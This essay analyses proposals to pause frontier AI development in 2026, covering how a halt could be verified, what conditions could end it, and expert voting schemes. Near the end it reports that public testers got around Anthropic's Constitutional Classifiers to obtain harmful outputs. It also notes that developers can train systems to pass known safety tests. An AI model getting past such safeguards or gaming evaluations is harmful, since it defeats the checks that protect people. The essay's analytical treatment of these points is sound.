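In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and arguing that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. According to TechRadar's article *Pacing The Frontier*, Anthropic committed to only the first of the essay's three steps, which was to give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems. Elon Musk and Sam Altman also supported slowing down.

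President Trump refused, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He said the fears were about things "that won't happen". Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts as talk of AI's "existential" risks go mainstream*, reports that Trump also attacked Anthropic. A government that thinks the risk is negligible will race in either of the game models. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and safety summits as evidence that fear of losing control is growing, but it has to grow among the people who decide whether to race.

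Chinese officials called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, so China's rejection of it is unsurprising. The reply doesn't show whether China would accept a halt that bound both countries equally.

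On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Gan, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

Amodei went further on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks while it improved security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Amodei still opposed a general pause, but proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

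Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about a fifteenth of the length of the training delay, which is six weeks or less, probably in part because Anthropic's other research and its competitors' work continue. The delay may still make Anthropic's own model safer, but it gives the world almost no extra time, which is roughly what one would expect from Gan's model of competing laboratories.

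### Would a halt need a surveillance state?

At a New York conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). If Hodak is right, a pause could take away much of people's privacy and freedom as well as delay the benefits of AI.

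Hendrycks's proposal is narrower than a ban on all training. It would exempt voice models and specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could also keep selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks had previously preferred narrow technical rules, but said companies had blocked them for years.

Inspectors could also focus on data centres instead of individuals. Gan describes a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would each declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities. AI companies and their researchers would have to accept intrusive inspections, but most people would not, because their computers are far too weak to matter. Inspectors would not have to catch everyone who cheated, since a 32% chance of discovery was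 enough to deter cheating in Gan's example.

That last reply is weaker than it sounds. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of success, which is hard to accept if success might lead to extinction. To catch 90% of secret programmes in time, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, and in Gan's example each would pay more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Gan's costs also leave out the security risk of letting a rival inspect your facilities, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman think is a major reason arms control is rare. Tan adds that inspections could set off a last-minute sprint if they showed a country that its rival was about to win.

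Hodak's objection becomes stronger the longer a halt lasts. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given system every year, after ten years someone could build a system forbidden today with about a thousandth of the chips. Inspectors would have to watch far more buildings, perhaps eventually including ordinary businesses and universities. A six-month halt would hardly face this problem, but an indefinite one would unless governments also restricted research on algorithms. To do that, they would have to monitor what scientists write and share.

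## What would have to happen for a pause to end?

A pause that starts because experts disagree and ends only when they agree would be permanent if they never agreed. If experts had a 5% chance of reaching agreement each year, the pause would last 20 years on average, with about an 8% chance of still being in force after 50. Agreement about AI could take longer. For the worried and sceptical forecasters of 2023, answering one of the best questions for resolving their disagreement would have closed only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts. If each further answer closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving it would take about 14 answers.

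Governments could choose a different way to end a pause. Finke compares several for an agreement in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train an AI system and then raise the cap in steps.

### Four tests for an ending

Finke applies four tests to a condition for ending a pause. The first is accuracy: the condition should be met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it cheaply and opponents of AI try to block it. The second is whether everyone can verify that the condition has been met. The third is sovereignty, meaning that each country keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind, since a country without one is more likely to cheat. The fourth is precedent in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

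| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

These grades are Finke's own judgements, and some look generous. Finke gives incident counts a medium grade for accuracy, but a few years of low counts under a cap are weak evidence of what would happen without one. Anyone who wanted the cap to stay could also cause an incident on purpose. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors, so a condition that required zero incidents would probably keep the cap in place permanently.

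"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it has almost no precedent. Finke looked at eight sets of treaties, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None names an achievement or a finding, such as scientists declaring a technology safe, that would end the whole treaty. Some have time limits, and most of the exit rules are for a single country that wants to leave early.

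### What to ask a council of experts

Governments could appoint a council of AI safety experts and raise the cap when the council approved, but they would first have to decide what to ask it.

One possibility is to estimate how likely human extinction is over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and to end the agreement once it no longer makes much difference. (Finke's paper states this condition the other way round, which must be a slip.) This test addresses the danger directly, but it relies on the question experts disagree about most. Governments might also reject the answer because they are more or less cautious than the council, or because they care more about a different danger, such as mass unemployment.

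The other possibility is a list of narrower problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The council might ask for a mathematical proof that a useful AI system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, though many developers think such proofs are out of reach. It might ask for a capable system whose every output researchers can explain using the concepts inside it, or it might set a practical test. Finke doesn't recommend any one of these and warns that none would be enough alone.

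Finke expects experts' beliefs to converge as the risks become more apparent and thinks dialogue would help, though it did little to bring the 2023 forecasters closer to agreement. But agreement that AI is dangerous would not be a reason to lift a pause.

### What happens if nobody agrees

Finke recommends setting the conditions for ending a pause later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the member countries would have to accept them. If the countries could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke bases this approach on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol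 two years later. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the exit conditions.

Any country could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Members would therefore have time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up.

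Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, chose nearly the opposite design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would ban anyone from training a new AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training with fewer than 10²² operations would be unrestricted. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform that many in roughly a week. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing each training run between the two limits. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could exempt work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

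The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, which would otherwise gradually undo the cap. The researchers cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the limit would match one that now takes 243 (3⁵) times as many operations, and the pause would be largely over without anyone having decided to end it.

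The researchers suggest four possible conditions for lifting the halt: a years-long record of success in alignment research, an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to do the work. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty's article on duration includes none of these conditions and provides only that the treaty has unlimited duration. Amendments need the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first consists of only the United States and China.

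Deadlock therefore tends to end Finke's pause but prolong the draft treaty's. Under Finke's plan, a country that wants to restart can reject every condition the new organisation proposes and wait for the five years to run out. Under the draft treaty, a country that is behind in AI can refuse to lift the halt for as long as the halt protects it. A member may withdraw from the treaty on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the other members may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

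The researchers defend the long halt by arguing that nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might also be too short. They add that their treaty would allow a long halt even if leaders later came to think a short one was acceptable. That is an advantage if the main worry is ending the pause too soon, but it is also what critics of a consensus rule fear.

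### "Until proven safe"

The Statement on Superintelligence, which demands broad scientific consensus, set off an argument in October 2025 about what would have to happen for a pause to end. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the Statement counterproductive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes Ball as saying that he would not have responded to a call never to build superintelligence. Ball was concerned about "the 'until proven safe' issue" because he did not see how existing research could proceed under it.

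Ball set out the reasoning in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, in which he faced Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. He argued that to find out whether superintelligence is safe, researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a confined setting, because speculation can't settle the question. Under a ban, he said, only a specially approved group could do that work, and its monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel", might also be dangerous. Ball also doubted that a law could define superintelligence without banning useful systems, such as one that solved the great open problems of mathematics and sped up science. He expected industries threatened by AI to use any powerful regulator against it.

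Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms society won't accept and leave companies to persuade independent experts that their systems were safe enough, as drug makers do. He said the builder of a nuclear reactor must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before construction starts. Ball replied that regulators seldom ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's parts and the way its makers manage risk, without requiring proof that it will never crash. Such standards are much harder to write for a technology with so many uses.

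Others defended the Statement as a declaration of intent. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that people can establish that they share a goal before they work out a plan. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised by the objection because he had assumed the condition was a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things.

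Mowshowitz's version is easier to satisfy than proof, but people would still have to agree on what level is acceptable. It also doesn't answer Ball's point about research. The draft treaty expects much tougher alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which it forbids. Experts would have to reach a consensus about superintelligence by studying weaker models, unless somebody had permission to study stronger ones. The globally monitored project on the researchers' list could have that permission, but it closely resembles the approved group that Ball warned about. Finke adds that such a project might become powerful compared with any single country, so governments might never create it, in which case the condition would never be met.

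The treaty's drafters reply that the alternative is worse. They think that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys the company, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. Both paths could concentrate power, so Ball's objection is a better argument about who should run the approved project than against a halt. It does show that a consensus condition needs a legal way to gather the evidence. Biologists had one after Asilomar, because most experiments continued under containment and officials relaxed the rules as results came in, though containing a superintelligence might be much harder than containing bacteria.

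### Could a pause become permanent?

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks the fear that AI development would not restart for an extremely long time is greatly exaggerated. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she considers the risk low because people will not forget about a technology that could do so much for them. She compares those who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She adds that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little.

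Later the same month, wolajacy (2026) took the other side in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI is advancing quickly because of a surge of investment that depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would be slow to return, and AI would advance only as computer chips gradually improved. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But improving chips would make AI cheaper to build every year, so the loss of investment explains a long delay better than a permanent stop.

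History partly supports Grace. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships until it lapsed in 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had unlimited duration, but the United States left in 2002 because it wanted missile defences. In both cases, a great power left once it badly wanted what the treaty forbade, and many governments would badly want superintelligence if they thought they could control it.

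Other restrictions have lasted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, although Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it. No country has left the Montreal Protocol either. These treaties restrict things that most countries can do without, so they are a poor guide to restrictions on a technology with major peaceful uses.

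Nuclear power is a better comparison. According to Matuschak's notes on *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace had earlier listed it with geoengineering and much of genetics as valuable technologies that safety concerns have slowed. Grace was showing that people can hold back a lucrative technology, but the list also shows that they may do so for a very long time. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and still had none running 35 years later. Yet Italians could see neighbouring France using reactors, and could import French electricity. During a worldwide halt on superintelligence, no country would be visibly benefiting from it, so there might be less pressure to restart.

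A permanent pause therefore seems unlikely, but one lasting several decades is quite possible. Whether that would be a disaster depends mostly on whose lives count, since someone who gives future generations full weight can accept a much longer pause.

The expected-value calculation can also include the danger of a permanent halt. At the hypothetical panel's usual stakes, a 10% chance that a pause never ends lowers expected value by at most 0.1 units, which a cut of 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk would offset. This illustrates Grace's point about stakes. But if success is worth 99 units instead of 1, missing out on it is as great a loss as going from the present to extinction. The same 10% chance then lowers expected value by up to 9.9 units, and the pause has to reduce extinction risk by up to 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Grace and wolajacy could therefore agree on how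 likely a pause is to become permanent and still disagree about whether to start one.

### Expiry, votes and tests

If a pause expires on a set date, nobody can prolong it by refusing to agree that it should end. But developers can spend the pause gathering chips and preparing to move quickly once it lapses, and everyone with an interest in the outcome knows exactly when to lobby. Such a pause is more likely to end while the danger is as great as before than to last too long.

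A company that pauses alone could use a different kind of expiry. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, favours a version in which the company stops training stronger models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. Irving is wary of companies promising to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about each other, which companies seldom do. Irving's own condition for resuming has some of the same weakness, because somebody has to decide whether the rivals have stopped, and a company that is losing customers will be tempted to decide that they haven't.

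If experts vote on when to end a pause, the main choice is how many must agree. Suppose ten experts vote once a year on whether the research is safe, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent across experts and years. The pause ends the first time enough of them vote that the research is safe.

| Votes needed | Safe research resumes at first vote | Within ten votes | Dangerous research resumes at first vote | Within ten votes |
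|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 85% | Over 99.9% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 8 of 10 | 38% | 99% | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 9 of 10 | 15% | 80% | 0.014% | 0.14% |

At the first vote, requiring near-unanimity to end the pause keeps 85% of safe research stopped, as critics of a consensus rule would expect. Over ten years, a simple majority looks much worse, because a vote to continue the pause only delays the research, while a single mistaken vote to end it could be fatal. Real experts don't form a fresh opinion every year, but if their views never changed, later votes would add nothing and a pause that survived the first vote would last indefinitely. Their views probably change somewhat from year to year, and the more often they vote, the larger the required majority should be.

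Whoever appoints the experts can manipulate a majority vote by adding sympathetic members. Requiring near-unanimity makes it harder to manipulate the vote to restart research but much easier to block a restart, since two holdouts out of ten are enough when nine votes are needed.

Requiring a measured safety result before ending a pause would make the decision depend less on opinion, but a system can pass a test and still be dangerous. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack Constitutional Classifiers, a defence meant to stop people from tricking an AI model into giving harmful answers. Finke reports that in about 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester got harmful output on all ten test questions. When the company then opened a public challenge, several people managed it within five days. If the first result had been the condition for ending a pause, the pause would have ended too early.

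Developers can train their systems to pass a known test, and people who want a permanent ban can insist on a test that no system could pass. Experts would still have to judge whether the test measured the right danger. A government could require that a system pass the test and that eight out of ten experts vote that the test was good enough. That question is narrower than the chance of extinction, so experts might agree on it sooner.
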